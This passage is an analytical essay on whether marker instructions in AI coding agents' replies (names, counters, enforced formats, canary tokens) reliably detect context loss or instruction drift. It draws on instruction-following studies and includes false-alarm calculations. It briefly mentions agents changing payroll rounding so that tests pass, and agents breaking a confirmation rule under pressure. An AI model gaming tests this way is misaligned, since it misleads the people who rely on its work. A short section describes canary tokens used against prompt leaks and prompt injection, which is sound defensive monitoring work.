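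Markers that change are harder to copy. If Kromer's agent chooses a new Latin phrase each time, its old replies still show the pattern of adding a phrase, but the agent has to find new words. In *Context Markers*, the emoji must change with the phase of work, so copying the last one will sometimes produce the wrong emoji. A harness could also send a new random string with each message and require the agent to repeat it, much like a question-and-answer watchdog. That would rule out copying from old replies, but it would show only that the model had read the latest message.

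### Why a counter is easier than counting

To write 71 in a sequence counter, the model needs only to see 70 and add one. The count stays correct even if the harness deletes replies 1 to 69, so it doesn't test the model's memory of those replies, even though its value grows with the session. The agent's counter exists only in the text, unlike a car's message counter, which is stored in the memory of the unit that sends the messages.

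Models also tend to continue a series of numbers even when they shouldn't. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3, followed by a question whose correct answer broke the series. In these tests and similar ones with repeated answers, OLMo3-7B strongly tended to continue the pattern instead of doing the task. The larger OLMo3-32B did the task more often, but sometimes suddenly switched to continuing the pattern. The paper links this behavior to induction heads and to "successor heads", attention heads that produce the next item in an ordered series.

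Counting events across a session is a different task. If the programmer asks how many files the agent has deleted so far, the model can't get the answer from the last number in the conversation, because the total depends on every deletion. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, measured the simplest version of this ability. They gave each model a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" separated by commas, and asked how many there were. They lengthened the row step by step and marked an answer right only if it was exact. A model's counting capacity is the length beyond which it no longer gives the exact count more than half the time.

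The median capacity of the 205 models tested was 50 items, and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317. The median rose only 1.6-fold across release years, while context windows grew about 80-fold. Accuracy typically fell abruptly, from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch only a tenth as long as the model's capacity, so a model with a capacity of 50 would go from mostly right to mostly wrong within about five items. Many wrong answers were round numbers or were off by exactly 100.

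Among 77 models tested both with and without reasoning before answering, the median change in capacity was zero, although the typical model used 224 times as many tokens when it reasoned. Reasoning helped far more on a task where models could write down a running value as they tracked objects swapping places. It improved 12 of 13 models, typically by a factor of 4.6. Dai and Fan explain that a model can write down an intermediate result and find it again later, but in a row of identical items it can't tie a partial count to the place where it stopped.

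A sequence counter is such a written result, updated in every reply. It can reach 300 in an agent that would lose count of 60 identical items. Real events in a session are easier to count than identical letters because they differ from one another and a model can list them, but harder because they are scattered among other text. When Dai and Fan mixed the target item with distractors and asked six open models for an immediate answer, accuracy fell to between 10% and 48%, even at counts that the models handled easily in a plain row. A correct "Reply 71" is therefore very weak evidence that the agent could report how many deletions it has made.

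A wrong number is more informative. If the agent writes "Reply 1" after reply 70, it probably still has the instruction but has lost every earlier number. If it writes "Reply 70" twice, the previous reply may be missing from its context, or the agent may have made a mistake.

### Formats that the harness or the training guarantees

A format invariant can be present because the model had no choice. Many model providers offer constrained decoding, often under the name "structured outputs", in which software restricts what the model can write to a given format. At each step, the model assigns a probability *p* to every token as usual. The software then sets the probability of any token that would break the format to zero and scales up the rest:

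*p*′(token) = *p*(token) / (sum of *p* over all permitted tokens)

If the required format allows only the value "ok" in SkillsIndex's JSON marker, `{"_canary": "ok"}`, the marker appears in every completed reply, whatever the state of the context. A model that has lost all its instructions might give "ok" a probability of 0.001, but because no other token is permitted, that probability becomes 0.001/0.001, or 1. The ratio is therefore exactly 1, and the marker's presence is no evidence that the model still has its instructions. The same is true if the harness, rather than the model, writes the heading or the first words of the reply. A missing JSON field points to a fault in the harness or a reply that broke off early.

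The output alone doesn't show whether the harness is enforcing a field. A user can test this by telling the agent to leave the field out once. If it appears anyway, either the harness is enforcing it or the model writes it so automatically that it is useless as a marker. Constrained decoding guarantees only the field's form. The harness can require a "Files changed" section, but the model still fills in the list, and a user can compare that list with the files that actually changed.

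Training can have a similar effect by making a format habitual. Reinforcement learning sometimes includes a format reward. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, earned one reward for a correct answer and another for placing its reasoning between set tags. The training method compared each answer with others to the same question. The format reward saturates once every answer in a group has the right format, because all the answers then earn the same format reward and it no longer affects training. The accuracy reward still separates right answers from wrong ones. A format rule is usually the same for every question, so a model should learn to follow it consistently long before it gets every question right.

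Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Format Inertia*, observed that order in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples and uses no rewards. They trained small models to interview patients before a medical appointment. A script checked whether each question had the required format, and another model judged whether it drew out useful clinical information. The results for Gemma-3 4B were:

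| Training | Turns in the correct format | Turns with a useful question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 87.2% |
| 1,000 dialogues, mostly short | 96.0% | 82.4% |
| 8,000 dialogues, mostly short | 96.6% | 81.1% |
| 1,000 dialogues, balanced by length | 96.7% | 89.1% |

The model learned almost all it would learn about format from the first 1,000 dialogues, and 7,000 more added 0.6 points. Meanwhile, its questions became less useful, and in long interviews it increasingly repeated itself in well-formed sentences. The balanced set shows that a model can learn a format without its content getting worse. Format also reveals little about how useful the questions are, because the models in the last three rows have nearly the same format scores, but their share of useful questions varies by eight points. The experiment didn't use a format reward, so it can't show how many training steps one takes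 to saturate.

A model can also keep to the requested format when its content is wrong. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, an earlier version of the counting study, Dai and Fan lengthened the rows until each model lost count. They report that only 501 of 9,797 outputs, about 5%, lacked the single number that the prompt asked for.

### Canary tokens in security

Security tools use random strings for two jobs that resemble drift monitoring, one of which is detecting prompt leaks. A developer puts a random string in an application's hidden instructions, and the harness searches every reply for it. Nothing in the application's task calls for the string, so finding it raises an alarm that the reply has revealed part of the hidden text. Not finding it is weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because a reply could reveal a different part of the instructions.

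The other job is detecting prompt injection, in which a web page, email or file contains instructions meant to take control of the agent. In a known-answer check, the harness first gives a model the suspect text along with an instruction to ignore it and repeat a secret string. If the string doesn't come back, something in the text has probably diverted the model. A missing marker is interpreted in the same way, but here the harness can run each check in a separate conversation with a new string, so there are no earlier replies to copy. Attackers can defeat both kinds of check, so passing one doesn't prove that a prompt is still secret or that a document is safe.

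### What each marker can show

| Marker | Context loss | Dilution | Substantive drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary phrase | Present: the instruction or an earlier use is probably in the context. Absent: both may be gone. | Present: not ruled out, because the model may be copying. Absent: likely, if the instruction is known to be in the context. | Present: no direct evidence about the work. Absent: a reason to check it. |
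| Canary token | Present: the string is almost certainly in the context, perhaps only in old replies. Absent or altered: it may be gone or reworded. | Same as for a canary phrase. | Same as for a canary phrase. |
| Sequence counter | Correct: the last number is probably in the context, but everything before it may be gone. Restarted or repeated: recent replies may be missing. | Correct: not ruled out, because continuing a series is easy. Absent: likely, if the instruction is known to be in the context. | Correct: no evidence that the agent can track events in the work. Wrong: a reason to check. |
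| Format invariant, written freely | Present: weak evidence, especially if training made the format habitual. Absent: the instruction and earlier examples may be gone. | Present: not ruled out, because of habit and copying. Absent: likely, if the instruction is known to be in the context. | Present: the contents may still be wrong. Absent: a reason to check. |
| Format invariant, enforced by the harness | Present: no evidence. Absent: a harness fault or an unfinished reply. | Present: no evidence. Absent: a harness fault or an unfinished reply. | Present: no evidence, though the contents can be checked. Absent: a harness fault or an unfinished reply. |

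## Does a missing marker mean that the context has degraded?

An agent can drop the name from its replies while every rule is still in its context and it still follows the ones that matter. So when the name disappears from reply 71, the programmer may be wrong to conclude that the agent has lost its other rules, or soon will. A missing marker is strong evidence of trouble only if agents that still follow their other instructions rarely drop it.

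juliusbrussee's case for the canary assumes that healthy agents rarely do, because using a name takes almost no effort and never gets harder. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested a rule that was about as easy. The agent broke it in roughly a third of cases.

### One comment, 16,050 functions

McMillan's rule was a line in CLAUDE.md that told Claude Code to begin the body of every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. The stated reason was that an internal audit system needed the comment. Claude Code then worked through one of five programming tasks from a single prompt, without human intervention. Afterwards, a script checked whether the first line in the body of each new or changed function was exactly that comment.

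The study covered 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on a small website template in 1,200 sessions and on Umami, a larger analytics program, in 150. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each worked on the template in 150 sessions.

In baseline sessions without a CLAUDE.md, the models wrote 1,669 functions and never used the comment. The comment therefore meets Kromer's requirement that a marker be something the model would never write by default.

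With the file in place, McMillan varied four things that users often blame when an agent ignores a rule. These are the results for Sonnet 4.6 on the template:

| What varied | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file, in five steps from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
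| Files: CLAUDE.md alone, plus AGENTS.md, plus two more CLAUDE.md files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| A rule in AGENTS.md against comments inside functions: absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically detectable, nor was any of the three combinations McMillan tested. This can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to find one. To distinguish between these, McMillan calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. The data favored no effect by about 10 to 1 for file length and about 19 to 1 for the contradicting rule. They gave no such support for position or the number of files, where the experiment rules out only differences of more than about six percentage points.

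The experiment tested a narrow range of lengths. A 250-line file is only two or three thousand tokens, so the experiment can't show what happens when 100,000 tokens of source code and test logs follow the rule, as in the payroll session. It does show that an agent can often drop an easy marker even when its rules file is short.

Switching from Sonnet to another model changed the results more than any change in file layout did. With the same 250-line file, Opus 4.6 used the comment in 54.9% of functions and Sonnet in 67.7%, though Sonnet used it in only 56.7% on Umami. Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, but it ran on a newer version of Claude Code that turned on adaptive thinking by default. It also replied with a question instead of code in 18 of its 100 sessions with a rules file. McMillan therefore doesn't attribute the higher rate to the model.

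### The decline within a session

The comment became rarer as a session went on, which was the largest effect McMillan found. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6% (an odds ratio of 0.944), where the odds are the share of functions with the comment divided by the share without it. If compliance starts at 80%, the odds are 4 to 1. Ten functions later, they are 4 × 0.944^10, or about 2.25 to 1, which is 69% compliance.

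This smooth curve averages sessions that behaved quite differently. Much of the drop came early. Of the 1,150 Sonnet sessions on the template that had a rules file, 756 contained at least one omission, and the median first omission in those sessions was at the fourth function.

The task mattered more than anything McMillan had set out to vary:

| Task | Functions per session | With the comment | Change in odds per function |
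|---|---|---|---|
| Add a health-check endpoint | 1.0 | 82.6% | too few functions |
| Write a button component | 1.2 | 84.4% | too few functions |
| Add a login system | 16.0 | 72.7% | none detectable |
| Rework the sidebar | 17.5 | 45.1% | −4.5% |
| Build an analytics page | 15.0 | 71.3% | −16.9% |

The sidebar was the only task that mainly involved changing existing code. McMillan warns against concluding from this one task that agents omit markers more often when they edit than when they write, because the two kinds of work also differed in many other ways.

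Compliance also depended on the type of file. On the analytics page, the agent put the comment in 98% of functions in component files (reusable pieces of a page) when they were among the first three functions of a session, 66% for functions 4 to 15, and 14% for functions 16 to 23. In page and layout files, compliance stayed high throughout, so the agent had probably not lost the rule altogether.

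McMillan had not planned to test for the decline but noticed it in the results, so it needs independent replication. It did appear in the same direction for Opus 4.6 and on Umami.

### Were these false alarms?

Context loss can't have caused most of the omissions. After first omitting the comment in a session, the agent still included it in 55.0% of later functions. Going by the baseline, an agent without the rule would never have written the comment, unless it was copying it from its earlier functions. In the 112 sessions where the agent explicitly acknowledged the rule, it still left the comment out of 28% of functions.

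A single omission was also too common to be a useful alarm. A programmer who stopped work at the first missing comment would have stopped nearly every session on the three larger tasks, which account for 690 of the 1,150 sessions. On the two small tasks, the agent left the comment out of only about 82 functions in all, so at most about 82 of the 756 sessions with an omission were on those tasks. At least 674 or so of the 690 sessions on the larger tasks, or about 98%, therefore had an omission.

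McMillan did not measure whether other rules failed when the marker did, so we don't know whether those stops would have been justified. The closest measure in the study is the share of each task's tests that the finished code passed. Sessions with more comments passed slightly more tests, but the association was no longer detectable once McMillan allowed for the task. The estimate was also very imprecise, with an odds ratio anywhere from 0.57 to 2.73, so a useful link between missing comments and bad code remains possible.

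A greeting may also be more reliable than a comment because it comes once per reply, always in the same place, which makes it easier to copy. The agent has to add the comment to every function while it is writing the code. McMillan's rates suggest that agents can drop easy rules in general, but they don't measure how often an agent would drop "Mr Tinkleberry".

### How many alarms are true?

Even if a marker lapses far more often in degraded sessions than in healthy ones, most of its lapses can still be false alarms, because healthy replies usually far outnumber degraded ones. The rates in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real marker.

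Suppose an agent writes 1,000 replies and is degraded in 50 of them, meaning that it has stopped following instructions other than the one to include the marker. The marker is missing from 80% of the degraded replies and, roughly as in McMillan's sessions, from 35% of the healthy ones.

- Degraded replies without the marker: 0.80 × 50 = 40 true alarms.
- Healthy replies without the marker: 0.35 × 950 = about 333 false alarms.

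Only 40 of the 373 alarms, or about 11%, are true. The programmer would have to investigate about nine lapses, on average, to find one real problem, and would still miss ten degraded replies that contained the marker.

Now suppose the marker is missing from only 2% of healthy replies. There are still 40 true alarms, but the false ones drop to 19, so about 68% are true. In general:

P(degraded | missing) = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*h*)

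Here *b* is the share of replies that are degraded, *d* is the share of degraded replies without the marker, and *h* is the share of healthy replies without it. When *b* is 5% and *d* is 80%, a reply without the marker is more likely to be degraded than healthy only if *h* is below about 4.2%.

Making the marker more sensitive hardly helps if *h* is high. With *h* at 35%, only 13% of alarms would be true even if the marker vanished from every degraded reply. A higher *b* helps much more. If 300 of the 1,000 replies were degraded, 240 of the 485 alarms would be true, or about half. A lapse therefore deserves more attention when there is already reason to suspect degradation, such as a compaction a moment earlier.

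### Waiting for a second miss

AgentsRoom warns the user only after two missed statuses in a row. This works very well if omissions are independent, meaning that while the agent's condition stays the same, a miss in one reply doesn't make a miss in the next more likely.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pairs of consecutive replies are degraded, and that omissions are independent. Both replies lack the marker in 0.80 × 0.80 = 64% of degraded pairs, which gives 32 true alarms. If healthy replies lack it 35% of the time, both do in about 12% of healthy pairs, which gives 116 false alarms. About 22% of alarms are then true, compared with 11% when a single missing marker raises the alarm. If healthy replies lack the marker only 2% of the time, fewer than one false alarm is expected, and about 99% of alarms are true.

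In practice, omissions probably cluster. A model that copies its earlier replies may copy one that lacks the marker, and part of a task can suppress the marker for as long as it lasts, as the component files did in McMillan's analytics task. The relevant measure is then the repeat rate, the chance that a healthy agent will miss the marker again right after missing it.

McMillan's figures suggest mild clustering, since agents omitted the comment from 45% of the functions after their first omission, compared with about 37% overall. Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *One Battle After Another*, found much stronger clustering in conversations where a simulated user kept adding and changing requirements. GPT-5 missed at least one current requirement in 27% of its replies overall, but in 71% of the replies that followed a failed one. Each conversation ended after three failed replies in a row.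 If the failures had been independent, conversations would have averaged about 68 replies, but they averaged 19.

The table applies these repeat rates to the example, assuming that degraded agents still miss the second marker 80% of the time:

| Alarm rule | True alarms | False alarms and share true, if 35% of healthy replies lapse | False alarms and share true, if 2% lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One miss | 40 | 333 (11% true) | 19 (68% true) |
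| Two misses, independent | 32 | 116 (22% true) | 0.4 (99% true) |
| Two misses, 45% repeat rate | 32 | 150 (18% true) | 9 (79% true) |
| Two misses, 71% repeat rate | 32 | 236 (12% true) | 13 (70% true) |

At a repeat rate of 71%, the two-miss rule is barely more accurate than reacting to the first lapse, and it catches eight fewer degraded cases and delays every warning by one reply. That rate is probably too high for a greeting. In the conversations that Jia and colleagues tested, requirements accumulated and a hard one could stay in force for several replies, whereas a greeting is no harder in one reply than in the next. Still, a user who waits for a second miss shouldn't assume that accuracy will improve nearly as much as it would if misses were independent.

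### How often do healthy agents drop simple rules?

Much depends on whether the healthy lapse rate is closer to 35% or 2%. Other studies suggest that the rate varies greatly with the rule, the model and the length of the session.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) tested 11 models in 50-turn conversations. In the simplest version, the user gave one rule about form or style at the start, such as being snarky in every response, and never changed it. Average compliance fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best overall performer, compliance fell by up to 12% in this and two other versions.

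Some models may have lost the rule itself, because the test cut off old text when a conversation outgrew the context window. But compliance fell by a similar 27% in another version of the test, which kept adding or replacing rules so that every current rule had appeared within the last 15 turns. Lost context is unlikely to explain that decline. The absolute compliance rates are less certain than the decline, because the model that judged the replies wrongly rejected about 12% of those that followed the rule.

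Shorter conversations may not show any decline. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found no trend in conversations of four to ten turns, and models followed a rule from the opening message as often as one from the latest. Most of the rules that programs could check were much harder than a greeting, such as putting a keyword at an exact position, and models satisfied only 37.5% of them on average. Adding more rules did not make each one more likely to fail, but it did raise the chance that at least one would. This is a problem for anyone who uses several markers and treats any lapse as an alarm. Three markers that each lapse independently in 2% of healthy replies would raise a false alarm in about 6% of those replies.

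A marker can also disappear and return while the instruction stays in the prompt. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) shows this in a system that includes the user's standing instructions in every prompt. The user asked for every response to begin with the letter r. The system's response did so in turn 1, did not in turn 4, and did again in turn 10.

For coding agents, the closest figures come from *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models on 60 realistic multi-turn tasks. Each task had 25 to 35 rules, spread across sources such as the system prompt, project files and the user's messages. The models followed between 72% and 86% of the rules that applied. They did worst on rules about the form of their output, at 70.9%, and every model scored below its own average on rules that went against models' default behavior.

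Most markers are rules of both kinds, so an unusual marker is better evidence when it appears but may also lapse more often in a healthy session. The percentages are rough, since a language model helped decide 87% of the verdicts, and in an earlier check its verdicts agreed with human ones only 69% of the time.

Averages like these can hide large differences between rules. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) wrote scripts to check whether agents' later changes followed the instructions in real projects' rules files. Agents complied more often than not, but most instructions were either followed consistently or never followed. If markers behave the same way, a given marker is likely to be either very steady or useless from the start, and a user can tell which from the first few replies.

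An agent may also leave out a required line because it never read the rule. Some open-source projects require contributors to disclose their use of AI. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 included the disclosure in 37% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 40%. In most of the recorded cases where an agent opened the policy, it did so only after feedback had named the clause it had broken. In a separate test condition that quoted the rule to the agents, the rates rose to 77% and 76%. Not having read the rule thus seems to explain many of the omissions, but agents that were given its exact words still left out the disclosure in almost a quarter of runs.

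### Reasoning and newer models

Reasoning before answering seems to reduce lapses. When Xu and colleagues turned reasoning on, the share of tasks in which the model satisfied every rule rose from 22.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.5 27B and from 16.0% to 28.0% for Qwen3.5 9B. Both gains were larger than the gain from replacing a 4B model with the 27B one. The model may use the extra text to plan around the rules and check its answer. That should help with a marker too, though a marker as simple as a greeting needs little planning. Reasoning also made the outputs seven to nine times as long.

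None of these studies measured whether a model from late 2026 keeps using a greeting. The closest result for such a model comes from *Concordat* (2026), which tested a more important rule. Agents handling requests such as flight changes had to get the customer's confirmation before changing anything. Under pressure, a Claude Haiku model broke the rule in 29 of 128 runs and GPT-4.1 in 13 of 50 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 never broke it, but it completed only 20 tasks and the test was looser.

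Twenty clean results are too few to establish a low lapse rate. If an agent's true lapse rate is *h* and its lapses are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *h*)^*n*. For 20 trials, that chance stays above 5% until *h* reaches about 14%, so 20 clean results don't show whether an agent lapses 2% or 10% of the time.

The same calculation applies to a user deciding how far to trust a marker. The user needs about 150 healthy replies without a lapse to be 95% confident that the lapse rate in healthy replies is below 2%. The user has to check the work in those replies to know that they were healthy, and should take them from many sessions and several kinds of task. If lapses cluster, 150 replies from one afternoon provide much less evidence than 150 independent trials.

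## When one instruction fails, do the others fail with it?

The false-alarm calculations assumed that a marker is missing from 80% of degraded replies but from a far smaller share of healthy ones. If the two rates were equal, a missing marker would be no evidence that the agent had stopped following its other instructions. A marker is useful as an alarm only if it tends to go missing in the same replies where the agent fails to follow the instructions that matter.

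Instructions can fail together when the failures share a cause. If the harness has deleted the opening message of the payroll session, the agent may lose the name, the rule about deleting and the rule about rounding together. But failures with separate causes can happen independently. For example, the agent might leave out the name because it is writing a terse status line, and change the rounding because a test won't pass otherwise. In principle, one failure could also directly cause another, but it is hard to see how leaving out the name would make an agent change a payroll module.

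### Measuring the link between two failures

The phi coefficient (φ) measures how strongly two yes-or-no events go together. It is 0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide and −1 if exactly one of them always happens. Suppose a programmer checks 100 replies for the marker and for one other rule:

| | Rule broken | Rule kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker missing | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Marker present | 8 | 72 | 80 |
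| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

If the four inner cells are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, reading left to right and then down, then:

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

Here φ = (12 × 72 − 8 × 8) / √(20 × 80 × 20 × 80) = 800/1,600 = 0.5. When the two failures are equally common, as in this table, phi equals the rate at which the agent breaks the rule in replies without the marker (60%) minus the rate in replies with it (10%).

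A shared cause has to be strong to produce a high phi. Suppose an agent is told to include a marker and follow a rule, and half of its replies come under heavy load. Under load it breaks each instruction 60% of the time instead of 30%, and the failures are otherwise unrelated. Phi is then only 0.09, and the agent breaks the rule in 50% of replies without the marker, compared with 45% of all replies.

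Now suppose that in one reply out of ten, something raises both failure rates from 5% to 95%. Losing the opening message might do this if the agent didn't keep copying the name. Phi is then 0.61, and a missing marker raises the chance of a broken rule from 14% to 66%. So a marker is much better at detecting a cause that makes several instructions fail together than one that makes each of them somewhat less reliable.

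### Up to twelve constraints in one reply

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) measured how often failures coincide in 15 models. For each task, the model had to write a short text on a given topic that met between 1 and 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types. For example, it might have to write an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, with several required words and without the letter e. Code checked every constraint, so the results don't depend on another model's judgment. Software also screened out combinations that no reply could satisfy, except in a separate set of deliberately impossible tasks.

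The models met fewer of the constraints as the number grew, and their chance of meeting all of them fell much faster:

| Constraints in the task | Share of constraints met | Replies that met all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| 8 | 40.7% | 5.7% |
| 12 | 29.2% | 1.4% |

On average, each added constraint reduced the share of constraints met to about 92% of its previous value. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, met all the constraints in at least half of its replies until there were seven constraints. Twelve of the models fell below half with three or fewer.

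The table doesn't show whether failures occur together. If every constraint had the same 40.7% chance of success and failures were independent, a reply would meet all eight less than 0.1% of the time (0.407^8), far below 5.7%. But the 40.7% is an average over large differences. GPT-5.5 still met 80% of constraints at that level, and some sets of eight are much easier than others.

Vasileva also made a prediction from each constraint's own pass rate, and it was still about four points too low at eight constraints. This gap is poor evidence that failures are linked, because the same method was 26 points too low for tasks with a single constraint, where there is no second constraint to fail.

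The phi coefficient is better evidence. Vasileva calculated it for 601 pairs of constraints in tasks with at least four constraints, separately for each model and number of constraints. Otherwise, weak models and overloaded prompts would have made unrelated failures seem linked. The mean phi was 0.067, and just over half of the pairs lay between −0.05 and 0.05.

For two constraints that each fail with probability *p*, the chance that the second fails when the first has failed is:

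P(second fails | first fails) = *p* + φ(1 − *p*)

With eight constraints, each one fails about 59% of the time. The expected failure rate of another constraint is 0.59 + 0.067 × 0.41, or about 62%, if one fails, and about 55% if it succeeds. A user who already expected most constraints to fail would learn very little from either result.

The same phi matters more when failures are rare. If an agent breaks each of two rules 5% of the time, knowing that it broke one would raise the chance that it also broke the other to about 11%, more than double the usual rate. There would still be an 89% chance that it had followed the other rule.

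Phi can also understate a link between failures that differ greatly in frequency. Suppose a marker is missing from 35% of replies, and the agent breaks an important rule in 2%, always in replies without the marker. Phi is only 0.19, even though checking for the marker would catch every failure. An average phi of 0.067 therefore doesn't prove that every marker is useless, but it does mean that a user needs evidence for a particular marker and rule before assuming that one failure signals the other.

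An older experiment on GPT-4o gave a similar result. According to *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), Harada and colleagues found that the model met each of ten requirements 85% of the time and all ten in 21% of its replies. If the failures were independent, it would have met all ten in about 20% of replies (0.85^10).

### Many rules and one intact marker

Even reliable models usually break at least one rule when given enough of them. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay and counted the replies that followed every rule. Claude Sonnet 5 followed them all in 94% of replies with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. The best model at 80 rules did so in 2% of replies.

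Part of the decline occurs because more rules give a model more chances to fail. If failures were independent, a model that follows 10 rules perfectly 94% of the time would follow each one 99.4% of the time. At the same rate per rule, it would follow 40 rules perfectly about 77% of the time. The actual figure was 24%, so the model must also have followed individual rules less reliably, or the rules must have become harder to fit together in one short essay.

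A long rules file therefore limits what an intact marker can show. If an agent has 80 rules of this kind, almost every reply with the marker will also break at least one other rule. Eliav reports how many replies were perfect but not how individual failures were correlated, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the marker-like rules (an exact first word and an exact closing sentence) failed along with the rest.

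### When several instructions do fail together

Vasileva found much higher values of phi for constraints that depend on the same feature of the reply. One pair required an exact number of sentences and an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word. A reply with the wrong number of sentences fails both, and phi was 0.50. It was 0.49 for two constraints on the numbers in a text and 0.52 for two on the document's format. The absolute value of phi averaged 0.113 for pairs that shared a feature and 0.058 for pairs that didn't.

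The instructions "begin with the name" and "leave the payroll rounding alone" share no such feature. The agent can follow or break the first one without touching the code. A required "Files changed" section is more closely tied to the coding work, because the agent has to know which files it changed to fill it in correctly.

Many instructions can also fail together when the whole reply breaks down. About half of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on possible tasks were refusals to attempt them. Eliav found Gemini Flash replies that contained no essay, only the end of what appeared to be the model's private check of its rules. Some Qwen replies kept repeating a short clause and never reached the required closing sentence.

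A marker adds little in these cases, because anyone reading the reply would notice a refusal or a missing essay. It could still help a script that processes replies no human reads. The required closing sentence worked this way in Eliav's experiment, where replies that never reached a valid one counted as failures.

Kutomanov studied a less visible breakdown by having GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, copy lists of random nouns while following rules such as "replace *lake* with *stone*". Under the lightest conditions, the model could handle about 37 or 38 rules and still get 95% of replacements right. But in 995 of 2,958 requests, it skipped lines, merged them or stopped early. The scoring could no longer match the lines after that point and counted every later replacement as wrong, so some of these failures may be artifacts of the scoring.

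The number of rules had no detectable effect on how often the model lost its place, once text length and the share of words to replace were held constant. Each doubling of the text length multiplied the odds of this error by about 11. The risk also grew as the model worked through its answer.

This means a marker's position affects which failures it can reveal. If a model lost its place partway through a reply, it would already have written a greeting at the top, so the greeting would not reveal the error. A closing marker would be missing from a reply that stopped early, but a model that skipped a few lines could still add it.

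### When following one instruction breaks another

An agent can also drop one instruction because it has followed another. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, gave three models up to 20 instructions at a time from a pool of 22 that code could check. In one reply, GPT-5-mini obeyed an instruction to answer in JSON. It failed four others, including two that required a heading and a "Summary:" line at the end, because the JSON had no place for them.

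They also tested each of the 231 pairs of instructions on its own. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible, such as writing at most 50 words and at least 150. In about 12% of the remaining 216, both instructions were followed together much less often than their separate success rates predicted. The 95% interval given for this share, 4.6% to 11.6%, doesn't quite contain it, so the exact figure is doubtful. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, always followed "exactly five bullets" and "include an Assumptions section" when given either one alone, but never followed both together.

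This seems to contradict Vasileva's finding that instructions rarely interfere, but Vasileva removed incompatible combinations before testing, while Anand and Chattaraj drew theirs at random, so some could conflict, as they might in a carelessly written prompt. Anand and Chattaraj also found many pairs that models followed together more often than expected. GPT-5-mini, whose performance fell the most as instructions were added, had the fewest conflicting pairs of the three models. Conflicts explain some failures well, but separate failures adding up appear to explain more of GPT-5-mini's overall decline.

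A marker gives a false alarm when it conflicts with a later instruction. If the programmer asks for the next report as pure JSON, an obedient agent has nowhere to put "Done, Mr Tinkleberry". The name disappears because the agent followed the latest instruction, which is a reason to trust it slightly more.

### Does the easiest instruction fail first?

According to juliusbrussee, the canary "dies first" because it is so easy to keep that only the model's weakening hold on the early instructions could explain its loss. Vasileva's results mostly suggest the opposite. As the number of constraints grew, those that needed a single decision lasted longest, and those the model had to track throughout the reply tended to fail soonest.

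With each added constraint, the success rate fell by about 1% of its original value for a ban on one word, about 3% for a requirement to include certain words, and 8.5% for a rule against using any word twice. In general, success rates fell twice as fast for constraints on a reply's structure, such as exact numbers of words or sentences, as for constraints on which words or letters it contained.

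Vasileva explains the difference by comparing full success with partial credit. On the rule against repeated words, replies earned 79% partial credit on average, but only 28% followed it completely. The models evidently interpreted the rule correctly but broke it somewhere in the reply. For required words, the gap between the two measures was only two points, because such a rule is hard to follow partially. The wider this gap was for a constraint, the faster its success rate tended to fall (a rank correlation of −0.58).

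An agent has to decide to greet the user only once, at the start of the reply, but it has to follow "Ask before deleting anything" every time it is about to delete something, perhaps in the middle of a long series of commands. If agents behave as the models did in this experiment, the greeting should usually outlast the deletion rule, and the lead time would be zero or negative. This is closer to SkillsIndex's reasoning that the harder rules fail at the same time as the marker or sooner.

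There are exceptions. McMillan's agents left out an easy comment in about a third of functions, so even an easy instruction may not be followed reliably. The marker's position matters too. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) tested whether models followed a formatting instruction while solving math problems. Compliance fell most for instructions that applied at the end of the reply, such as closing with an exact phrase, and stayed at or near 100% for prohibitions, such as a ban on commas. Each kind of instruction had only six test items, so the individual figures are rough.

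A closing marker might therefore disappear before the agent breaks a prohibition like "leave the rounding as it is". But the experiment didn't test anything like leaving code alone when changing it would make the tests pass, which is very different from avoiding commas while writing.

Anand and Chattaraj also found that marker-like instructions were among the first to fail. As instructions accumulated, success fell especially fast on "begin with 'Answer:'" and "end with a 'Summary:' line", while bans on question marks and on the word "however" held up well. The way the prompts were built may explain much of this. Three of the other instructions make it impossible to open with "Answer:", because they require the reply to be in JSON, all in lowercase or entirely inside a code block. A set of 20 instructions leaves out only two of the 22, so any such set that includes "Answer:" also includes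 at least one instruction that contradicts it. About half of the sets of five that include "Answer:" also have such a contradiction.

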